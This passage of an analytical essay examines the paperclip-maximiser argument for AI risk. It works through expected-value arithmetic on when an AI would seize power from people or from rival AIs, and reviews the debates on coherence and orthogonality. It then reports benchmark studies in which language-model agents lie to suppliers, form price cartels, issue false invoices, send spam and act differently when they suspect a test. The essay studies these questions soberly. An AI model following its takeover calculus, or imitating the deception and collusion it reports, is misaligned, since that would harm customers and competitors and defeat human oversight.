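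Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade can promote peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less Hindu-Muslim violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could replace the other with machines, as a paperclip maximiser might be able to do with people.

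The arithmetic also depends on trade lasting. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but it could also make attacking the better option. If each exchange has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, the two sides can expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 to each side, which is less than the gain from attacking. With billions of small contracts a year, the chance of any one being the last might be low enough to favour trade, but the AI would have to believe that it was.

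A more serious difficulty is that the winner of the war gets 5,000 and then nothing more, while the traders go on getting richer. A victorious paperclip maximiser would also go on getting richer, since it would have the surviving factories to itself. The choice between trade and war therefore depends on how much people add to production compared with how much they take out of it.

Suppose that the world economy, with people in it, makes 100 units a year and the AI's share is 60. An attack has a 90 per cent chance of success and destroys a fifth of the machinery. If half of all production depends on human workers, the AI can expect

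0.9 × 0.8 × 50 = 36

units a year from attacking, so it keeps trading. Once robots can do all the work, it can expect

0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72,

and it attacks. The damage would not deter it for long, because an economy that doubles every year replaces a lost fifth of its machinery in about four months, whereas people would want their 40 units every year.

A paperclip maximiser would therefore make good use of contract rights while it needed miners and electricians, which could be some years. It would put all its profit into steelworks and robots, and its chance of winning a war would grow each year. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger. They divide AIs into those too weak to threaten people, those strong enough to fight but with something to lose, and those that could win with almost no losses. Rights help only with the middle group. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first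 serious candidates for rights belong to the strongest group.

To keep an AI in the middle group, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to its rights. It could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, copy itself freely or buy weapons, and it would have to disclose how it used its computers. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if nobody had been harmed yet. Such rules might work against an AI whose goal is to find primes and which mainly needs chips. They would be harder to apply to an AI that makes paperclips, because a steelworks that makes wire can also make guns. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI much more than people. To deter an AI that makes steel paperclips, people would also have to threaten steelworks and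 power stations, which they need themselves.

The proposal would be worth something even if it only postponed the conflict. People could use the extra years to build defences, and might learn from the AI's accounts what it was really buying. But delay would make things worse if they had a good chance of winning early and none later.

### Several AIs

So far the paperclip AI has dealt only with people. It would be more cautious if there were also a second AI of similar strength whose goal was to make staples, because attacking anyone could leave it open to attack by the second AI.

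Salib and Goldstein use a standard model of war that fits this case well. Two equal sides each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the fighting destroys 20 per cent of what they are fighting over. Each side can expect to gain 40 per cent of the original total by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. The two AIs could divide the iron equally even if neither valued the other's products. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that powerful agents with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. The post is replying to Bostrom's fable of the sparrows that look for an owl chick to raise as their servant.

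But peace between the AIs need not protect people. Suppose that the paperclip AI and the staple AI each control 40 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 20. The AIs could agree to take people's share and split it. People are safer if each AI wants them as allies, or fears that violating their property rights would encourage the other AI to violate its rights too. But the AIs could agree to protect only owners strong enough to defend themselves. Even an AI that is indifferent to people is dangerous, because it will still use their land.

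Rivalry also increases what an AI loses by being kind. An AI with the universe to itself loses almost nothing by delaying a month. If it has competitors and everyone's industry doubles yearly, a month's delay puts it 6 per cent behind, and if nanofactories double every hour, a month's delay means losing. It also doesn't help much if most AIs are easily satisfied. Yudkowsky observes that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

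A balance between AIs may not last. If the paperclip AI and the staple AI start with equal industry, but the paperclip AI's doubles every year and the staple AI's every eight months, the staple AI's will be four times as large after four years. The paperclip AI has a reason to attack before then. Salib and Goldstein describe the same pressure between people and an AI that is growing stronger, and call it a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

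If one AI pulls far enough ahead, it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. In the first calculation, raise p to 0.99 and cut c to 1. Seizure is then worth

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 50 − 1 = 97.5,

so people and rival AIs would have to offer it more than 97.5 per cent of everything to keep the peace. This is the case in which Tarsney's nearly absolute power becomes attractive to almost any agent. If progress is gradual and several AIs keep pace with one another, trade and law have a better chance of lasting, although people might lose their place in both.

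### The comparison with corporations

Some readers think that companies already behave like the paperclip maximiser. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known version of this comparison after Elon Musk described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) wrote that technology companies already pursue growth with no thought for the damage. He argued that they lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. Their managers may have it as individuals, but the market does not reward them for using it. Chiang concluded that billionaires fear a ruthless AI because they imagine it behaving as they do.

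Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) argues that Facebook consists of people who know that offline friendships matter, but that the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A paperclip maximiser could likewise understand what it was doing to people and have no reason to stop. Chiang treats the maximiser's failure to reconsider as a lack of intelligence, but reconsidering would change nothing if it judged the result by the number of clips.

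The comparison does not show that the fear of AI is mistaken. Slate Star Codex compares that inference to arguing that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant on Earth because stars are the real ones. Several readers replied that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. Read that way, his case is reasonable, but it is little evidence of how an AI would behave.

Even as an account of companies, Chiang's argument leaves out much of what restrains them. *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist's reply on Digitopoly, argues that scrutiny from competition authorities limits how far Google, Facebook and Amazon use their power. Companies that depend on their users also have to avoid driving them away. Chiang took Facebook's failure to offer a paid version without advertisements as proof that it cared only about advertising. The reply's explanation is that users would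 not pay as much as the advertisements bring in, probably because the advertisements do not annoy them very much.

An ordinary paperclip company has to stop making clips when nobody will buy more. Its workers can resign, strike or tell a newspaper what they have seen, and its owners need air and food. It owns its factories only because courts and police will enforce its title to them. A maximiser with robots, its own power stations and a way to defend them would need none of these people. Comparing the AI to a company therefore works quite well for its first years, when it still buys wire and pays wages, but becomes less accurate each time the AI stops depending on one of these groups.

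Companies have sometimes come close to that kind of independence. The English East India Company mainly traded for its first century and a half. Once it had an army strong enough to defeat Indian rulers, it took over the tax revenues of Bengal. Parliament was able to end its rule in 1858 because the Company governed under a charter that needed Parliament's renewal.

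## Whether a capable AI would have such a goal

We have so far assumed that the paperclip maximiser wants only paperclips, whereas even the East India Company had shareholders who wanted other things besides profit. This assumption has two parts, which need separate arguments. The first is that a capable AI would choose its actions by maximising something, and the second is that it would maximise something as simple as the number of paperclips.

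### Sure losses

The usual case for the first part is the coherence argument. Tarsney, who doubts it, summarises it in a footnote as the claim that agents that do not maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, and that any process that optimises an agent will penalise those losses until they disappear. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that an AI has reason to maximise expected utility because it would otherwise lose things it wants, whatever those are.

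Suppose the factory AI cares about making clips and keeping the river clean, but has no way to weigh one against the other. Plan A makes 12 million clips and pollutes the river. Plan B makes 10 million and keeps it clean. Plan C makes 11.9 million and pollutes it. The AI prefers A to C, but has no preference between B and either of the others. It starts with A. A consultant suggests switching to B, then from B to C, and the AI objects to neither switch. It ends up with a river as dirty as under plan A and 100,000 fewer clips. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the consultant could charge for each switch and keep going.

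An exchange rate between clips and the river would protect the AI. If a clean river is worth 3 million clips to it, B is worth 13 million, so the AI accepts the first switch and refuses the second. If a clean river is worth 1.5 million, B is worth 11.5 million, so the AI refuses the first. Any other rate would also work, and an AI with such a rate effectively has a single utility function that covers both.

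The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the critics Tarsney cites, replied in 2023 that an agent without an exchange rate can escape the pump by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the AI refuses C and keeps B. Thornley also pointed out that the famous theorems about expected utility assume that an agent can rank every pair of options, and are not stated in terms of sure losses. He has since proposed using such gaps in an AI's preferences to make it safer. An AI might prefer more clips to fewer when two futures are the same length, but have no preference between a short future and a long one. It would then have no reason to give up clips to delay a shutdown.

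Thornley's rule does not prevent every loss. Suppose a coin toss will decide the AI's options. On heads, it chooses between 12 million clips with a dirty river and 10 million with a clean one; on tails, between 11 million with a dirty river and 10 million with a clean one. An AI without an exchange rate might keep the river clean on heads and pollute it on tails, which yields 10.5 million clips on average and an even chance of a clean river. Polluting on heads and keeping the river clean on tails yields an average of 11 million with the same chance of a clean river. An AI that planned for both cases in advance would notice this, and its plan would look as if the AI had an exchange rate.

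*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) concludes that the coherence argument fails, though Bales thinks the way it fails can teach people something about modelling advanced AI. Harris's *Summary* of the paper lists three claims needed to predict an AI's behaviour this way: that the AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do.

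All three claims are open to doubt. The first is doubtful because training removes only the losses that occur in training, so it may leave an AI open to others. Thornley's rule is a problem for the second. The third is doubtful because a utility function can be about anything. A machine that only flashes a light maximises a utility function that gives 1 to flashing and 0 to everything else. Someone who knows only that an AI maximises some utility function therefore cannot tell whether it will build steelworks.

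This leaves a modest prediction that training will make an AI fairly consistent about trade-offs it often faces, if inconsistency reduces its reward. Such consistency doesn't make the AI's goal simple. A factory AI that values a clean river at 3 million paperclips is as coherent as a paperclip maximiser, and it could also value its workers, its customers and many other things.

### Too wise for paperclips

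The best defence of the orthogonality thesis is to ask how a superintelligence would conclude that paperclips are not worth making, as many people feel it would. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result, so it nearly always keeps its present one. Greater intelligence would make its estimate of that number more accurate but would not give it another standard.

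The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent AI could not rise above making paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so had never been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal.

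Häggström also describes a case in which the maximiser would give up its goal. A stronger AI that can read the maximiser's code orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The heap would use about 40 years of the world's present steel output. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser accepts because obeying leads to more paperclips. He notes that it might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a recent and disputed theory designed partly to resist blackmail.

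Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that AIs that can partly see one another's utility functions may have reason to rewrite their own so that they can bargain, promise and threaten more effectively. In a very competitive world, they might converge on nearly the same utility function. This would be an exception to the orthogonality thesis, because an AI's intelligence would affect its final goal. But the shared goal would be one that helped in negotiations, and it might include no more concern for human welfare than the goal of making paperclips does.

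### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control concerns general intelligence, the broad ability that people have. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving goals set by something else. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense, but say that the two cannot then be combined.

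Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved program for the board game Go. In the usual story, it can work out that it will lose if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet it never concludes that winning by bribery is dishonourable, or that some things matter more than Go. Today's game programs are harmless because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to consider the wider situation. An adult who does this while playing chess with a child may decide to let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could consider so much would not also question its own goal.

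Häggström replies that the AI can consider whether killing everyone would be bad without concluding that it would be. Intelligence makes people less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone would be bad is also false, provided the killing does not affect the number of wins. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the AI will recognise that the claim is true, but its goal gives it no reason to act on it. Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, including the ability to reason about ethics.

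Moral insight would stop the AI only if moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but gives the possibility some weight, which lowers the estimated risk from AI without eliminating it. Even if all three are true, the moral truth might not favour humanity. Bostrom considered the possibility that only pleasure matters, in which case a perfectly moral AI might replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram.

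Müller and Cannon argue that an AI might reject its goal, since people sometimes reject theirs. But people have many concerns and usually judge one of them by the others. An adult who lets a child win at chess does so because she already cares more about the child than about the game. Someone who cared only about winning would have no other concern to weigh against it. The objection is therefore weak against a pure maximiser but stronger against an AI with several goals. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, which is all that Bostrom's factory example requires.

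The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that such an AI is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who defend this claim and then argue as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong essay, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it argues that we should not expect an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay bound to a crude goal that emerged by accident in training. The essay draws on Jessica Taylor's argument that an agent's values are not separate from its beliefs. For example, an AI that learnt to value paperclips from photographs of a factory would later have to decide whether a molecular shape counts as a paperclip, which the photographs would not settle.

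Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a middle position, in which an AI's goal might drift as it reflects until it reaches one of a limited number of stable goals. Engineers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, and they would have to start the AI near a stable goal acceptable to people. Nobody knows whether making paperclips would be a stable goal.

### Understanding an instruction

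Another objection is that a capable AI would know that its makers did not want the Earth turned into paperclips. Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that the AI may know this, but its final goal is what the programmers wrote, which may differ from what they meant. People can similarly understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and still use contraception. A paperclip maximiser would use its knowledge of its makers' intentions mainly to predict when they would interfere.

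Whether an AI understands what people mean before it becomes superintelligent also matters. Readers of *Varieties of doom*, another LessWrong post, disagreed about whether Bostrom expected this. If a weak AI already understands, its makers can train it to do what it understands them to mean, instead of trying to define a paperclip completely in code. Today's language models understand ordinary instructions well, which makes the story of the over-literal factory AI less plausible than it was in 2014. Makers would still have to get an AI to adopt their intention, since training might only teach it to recognise that intention.

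Thorstad thinks language models have already gone some way towards this. He follows Goldstein and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such models are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal because they understand morality well. He tested this claim with a story by Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to try out drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this as its only aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm". Unlike a maximiser, it treated the crude goal as one concern among several.

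This exchange is limited evidence about more powerful AIs. Thorstad gave the model its crude goal in a prompt, while its other values came from training. The exchange suggests that a short instruction does not easily displace those values, but it does not show what an AI would value if its developers trained it hard for a single measurable result. Thorstad also named the atrocity himself, whereas an AI running a cancer programme would have to notice harm that might be spread over thousands of steps in its own plan.

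MIRI's *The Problem* adds that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. A paperclip maximiser that expected its developers to retrain it after a wrong answer would give the same answer as GPT-4o, just as it would cooperate with the factory owners' review. A conversation therefore cannot rule out a hidden maximiser, but it gives no reason to think there is one either. GPT-4o learnt from text in which people constantly weigh one aim against another, so the simpler explanation for its answer is that it learnt to do the same.

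### How training forms goals

Developers train a language model rather than writing a utility function into it. They start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To predict what nurses, salesmen and villains will say, the network has to represent many people's aims, without necessarily adopting any of them. The developers then reward answers that people or other models judge to be helpful, honest and harmless. They may also set the model long tasks, such as repairing software, and reward it for succeeding. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes slightly more likely. When the model is in use, the user's instruction gives it a further, temporary goal.

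*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes similar pressures on an imagined future model. One part of its training rewards good conduct, another rewards pursuing whatever goal is in the prompt, and training on long tasks teaches it to stick to a goal for some time. Because these rewards differ and later training may not erase what earlier training taught, the model would probably end up with a mixture of general concerns, habits that appear only in certain situations, and a tendency to finish its current task.

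The reward used to train an AI does not determine which goal it learns. If the factory's owners train an AI by rewarding it whenever a counter at the end of the line records more clips, it might come to value the clips, the number on the counter, or the owners' approval. AIs with these three goals could behave identically until one of them found a way to tamper with the counter, or the owners asked for fewer clips. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that behaviour is always consistent with many goals, so AIs trained on behaviour will by default have goals that nobody intended.

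Simple systems have made mistakes of this kind. Thorstad mentions an agent that learnt to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learnt to harvest trees where they were plentiful and kept cutting as fast as it could where they were scarce. He expects such errors to become rarer as training covers more situations, and says that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. This is a good reason to doubt that a language model would mistake making paperclips for what its makers want. It is weaker evidence about how a model would act in situations that no training has covered, such as having the chance to take over the steel industry.

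A mixture of goals would not necessarily protect people. In one dangerous case, which Thorstad calls rapid swamping, an AI could achieve so much of some goal that the gain would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Suppose an AI values paperclips, but also values leaving people in charge as much as it values 10²⁰ clips. The world's known ore reserves would make about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ clips, so it would not seize power to get them. The iron in the whole Earth would make 2.6 × 10²⁷ clips, so it would seize power if it could reach that iron. If the total value it placed on paperclips levelled off below the value it placed on leaving people in charge, it would leave them in charge in both cases. Training involves ordinary numbers of clips, so it gives developers little evidence about whether the value would level off.

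### MIRI, Larson and Walsh

Three recent accounts disagree about how much danger there is and where it lies. In an essay posted to LessWrong in August 2025, MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which always plays to win and changes its tactics whenever something gets in its way. Companies want AIs that can finish long projects, so MIRI expects them to build AIs with the same persistence.

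MIRI expects a capable AI to pursue unpredictable stand-ins for whatever its developers rewarded, rather than a simple goal such as making paperclips. It compares training with evolution. Natural selection had one simple criterion, the spread of an organism's genes, but it produced people with many desires. One is a taste for sweet food, which used to lead people to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. In MIRI's view, developers have so little control over an AI's goals that they cannot give it even a carelessly chosen one. An AI with a complicated set of goals could still end up making the same thing over and over, as in Yudkowsky's version of the story.

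The step from persistence to a lasting goal is the weakest part of this account. A builder who overcomes every obstacle to finish a bridge does not then cover the country in bridges, and the chess program Stockfish does not plan for its next game. A capable AI could similarly be relentless within each task and have no goal between tasks. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon. An estimate that high requires this step and several others to be nearly certain. A reader of *The Problem* on LessWrong thought that even three years of work with nearly human-level AIs before superintelligence arrived would cut the chance of an AI takeover to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

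In his essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the writer Erik J. Larson doubts that the paperclip maximiser can teach people much about AI and argues that it reveals more about human intuitions and fears. He discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Leibniz, who imagined walking into a giant thinking machine and seeing parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. People who think the mind is purely physical can see the appeal of this picture and still reject the conclusion that physical parts cannot explain perception.

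Larson's complaint is fair about the AI's goal. Bostrom stipulated that goal, so the story cannot be evidence that a real AI would have it. But what the AI does next depends much less on the reader's intuitions, since the off-switch calculation, for example, has the same result whether or not anyone finds it frightening.

The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh blames the instructions people give. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), a Live Science extract from his book *God AI*, warns of a poorly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI. In the myth, Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and got exactly that. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Walsh ranks the paperclip scenario as the second least likely of five, but not because of the AI's goal. He thinks the story confuses intelligence with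 power, because paperclip factories need planning permission and their opponents could go to court. That would restrain the AI for as long as it depended on people who obeyed the courts.

Language models' ability to understand what people mean is much stronger evidence against Walsh's version of the danger than against MIRI's. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o a wish much like Midas's, it did not take him literally. In MIRI's version, the AI understands the prompt perfectly but has learnt a different goal in training.

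## What AI systems told to maximise something have done

Since 2025, researchers have given language models goals much closer to the factory AI's goal than Thorstad's question was, such as making as much money as possible in a year. Some models have lied to suppliers, fixed prices with competitors and billed strangers for work they never did, while others have been idle most of the time.

A paperclip maximiser might also lie or fix prices, but such conduct has at least four possible explanations. Suppose a model that runs a shop invents a competitor's low price to get a discount. The model may be pursuing the discount as an instrumental goal because it expects a higher profit. It may be obeying a prompt that stresses profit so strongly that honesty seems optional. It may be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training, whether or not it raises profit in this shop. Or it may be imitating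 ruthless AIs or traders in the stories it learnt from. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. A milder prompt would help if the model was obeying its prompt, but would do little to change a habit from training.

### A year with a vending machine

The test most like running the small factory is Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The paper *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presents the first version partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many dangerous scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread delivery dates, lost track of orders or fell into long, irrelevant "meltdown" loops, from which it rarely recovered.

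In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In at least some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to do whatever it took to maximise that balance. The goal therefore resembles making as many paperclips as possible by a set date, with dollars in place of paperclips.

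In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another and trade, but each has its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results for recent models. The balances below are averages from solo runs, while the descriptions of the models' behaviour also cover the Arena.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
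|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

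Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was still in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

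These lies look instrumental, because the false figures were useful and Opus 5.5 put some effort into calculating them. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so a high balance did not require deceit. The models worked under the same kind of prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why Astra was honest and Sol was not. Some models may take a demand for profit more literally than others. OpenAI makes both Astra and Sol, which suggests that differences in training matter.

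### Price-fixing

Andon Labs had already seen worse conduct in the Arena. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reported that the later model still joined cartels, but less often. Andon Labs found no deceit or power-seeking. The model also earned much less, partly because dishonest suppliers deceived it.

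Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. In further business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

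Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. A pure maximiser would have compared only the expected profit from each offence. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct. Training could produce this pattern if graders punished obvious fraud but missed subtler offences.

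TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Opus 5 had recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed dividing up products and setting minimum prices. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games.

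Breaking a price agreement can be profitable. Suppose two vending-machine operators each sell 100 bottles a week at $3. Each bottle costs them $1, so each operator makes $200. If one secretly cuts its price to $2.50 and its sales rise to 160, it makes $240, while its competitor sells 40 bottles and makes $80. A profit-maximiser would consider this if it expected to gain more than it would lose when the competitor retaliated. But textbooks and novels describe many cartels that collapse this way, so a model could also have learnt from human examples to agree on prices and then secretly undercut its competitor.

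### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a simulation than when it treats its customers as real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on another Andon Labs post, says that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the benchmark's paper, including the way the simulation modelled demand for each product. Fable 5.2 treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It was partly right, since Andon Labs does build closures and complaints into the simulation. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale discounts and finished twelfth.

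A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse or better. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told it was being tested. On a task with an obvious chance to cheat, it cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they give some reason to doubt that a model will behave the same way in a recognisable test as in an ordinary job.

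### Telling the explanations apart

Andon Labs could learn much more by changing one feature of the simulation at a time:

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goal | Suppliers ignore claims about competitors' prices, and the model knows this | It stops inventing prices |
| Strongly worded prompt | The prompt asks for a well-run business and does not mention a sole measure of success | It stops inventing prices |
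| Habit from training | Versions of the model from before and after training on business tasks run the same shop | Only the later version invents prices |
| Imitation of stories | Developers train a similar model without stories about scheming AIs or ruthless traders | The new model invents fewer prices |

The first two changes would be cheap. A simulated year costs about $104 in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so running the original and both altered versions 24 times each would cost about $7,500 with Sol or $34,000 with Opus 5.5. If the cartel rates for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had come from 24 runs each instead of 12, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons.

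The other two changes need access to a model's training, which usually only its developer has. Even then, training may have taught the model to lie only when lying is useful, which would be hard to distinguish from instrumental reasoning. A shop with an opportunity for deceit unlike any in training would help, because a model that reasons about means should sometimes find that opportunity, while one that only repeats deceptions it learned in training should miss it.

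### Real money

Two other groups of agents have tried to make money outside a simulation. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had 72 hours, $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it instead invoiced strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The agents earned nothing, and the experiment cost nearly $3,200, mostly in computing fees.

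The false invoices were a way to get money, which fits the instrumental explanation, but a poor one, since most people do not pay bills for work they never ordered. The instruction set no limits, which may also have contributed. The model may also have been imitating something in its training data, though more likely accounts of human spammers than stories about AI. Repeating the experiment with an added sentence asking for money only from willing customers would show how much the behaviour depended on the wording.

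Almost every agent also slept for most of the contest, and one called Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. A maximiser might sleep if it expected every available action to lose money, but otherwise it would have looked for better customers. The sleeping agents may have run out of ideas, or learnt in training to stop when they had nothing obvious to do. Paying them a small, certain amount for each completed hour of work would help to distinguish these possibilities, since a maximiser would then stay awake.

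In the newer contest, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent their own businesses and compete for profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. By Andon Labs' figures, Astra's businesses lost an average of $89 each and made no sales, Claude's lost an average of $203 each and made 11 sales in total, and Gemini's lost an average of $256 each and made one sale in total.

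Astra won mainly by spending little. A business that did nothing would have beaten all 15, so an agent that cared only about its final balance and foresaw these results would have spent nothing. The models may have wrongly expected to make a profit. They may also have treated "run a business" as the task and profit as a way of judging it, as the request would ordinarily be understood. Telling each model that it could keep its $1,000 untouched, and that this would count as a valid result, would distinguish between these explanations.

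The contest's rules excluded the kind of spam that Bottleneck Labs saw. But the two groups used different models and set-ups, so the comparison does not show that clearer rules alone improve behaviour.

### Factories in a video game

Factorio, a video game in which players mine ore and build automated factories, is closer to the industrial side of the paperclip story than making money is. In the *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), language models play the game by writing programs. One setting has the open-ended goal of building the largest factory possible. The models of early 2025 discovered some ways to grow faster, such as electric drills, but could not automate complicated products such as electronic circuits. Models have improved so much since then that these failures are a poor guide to what the best ones could build now.

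Building an electric drill is a good example of an instrumental goal, because the model does it to get more ore. But the model was told to build a large factory, so expansion was also part of the task. Training on programming and written guides to the game could also have taught a model to build drills without much planning. A more informative test would be to tell a model to make exactly 1,000 iron plates, with no credit for extra ones and plenty of ore nearby. If it kept building mines after reaching 1,000, it would no longer be following its instructions. Repeating the test in an unfamiliar game with no written guides would then help to distinguish a general habit of expansion from imitation.

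### Goals with an upper limit

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models limited goals of roughly this kind, though without factories. In one test, a model has to keep two randomly fluctuating quantities close to their targets. At each step it chooses how much to add to each and receives a reward, which falls if a quantity is too low or too high. They ran each test ten times, for 100 steps at a time, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models that are now well out of date.

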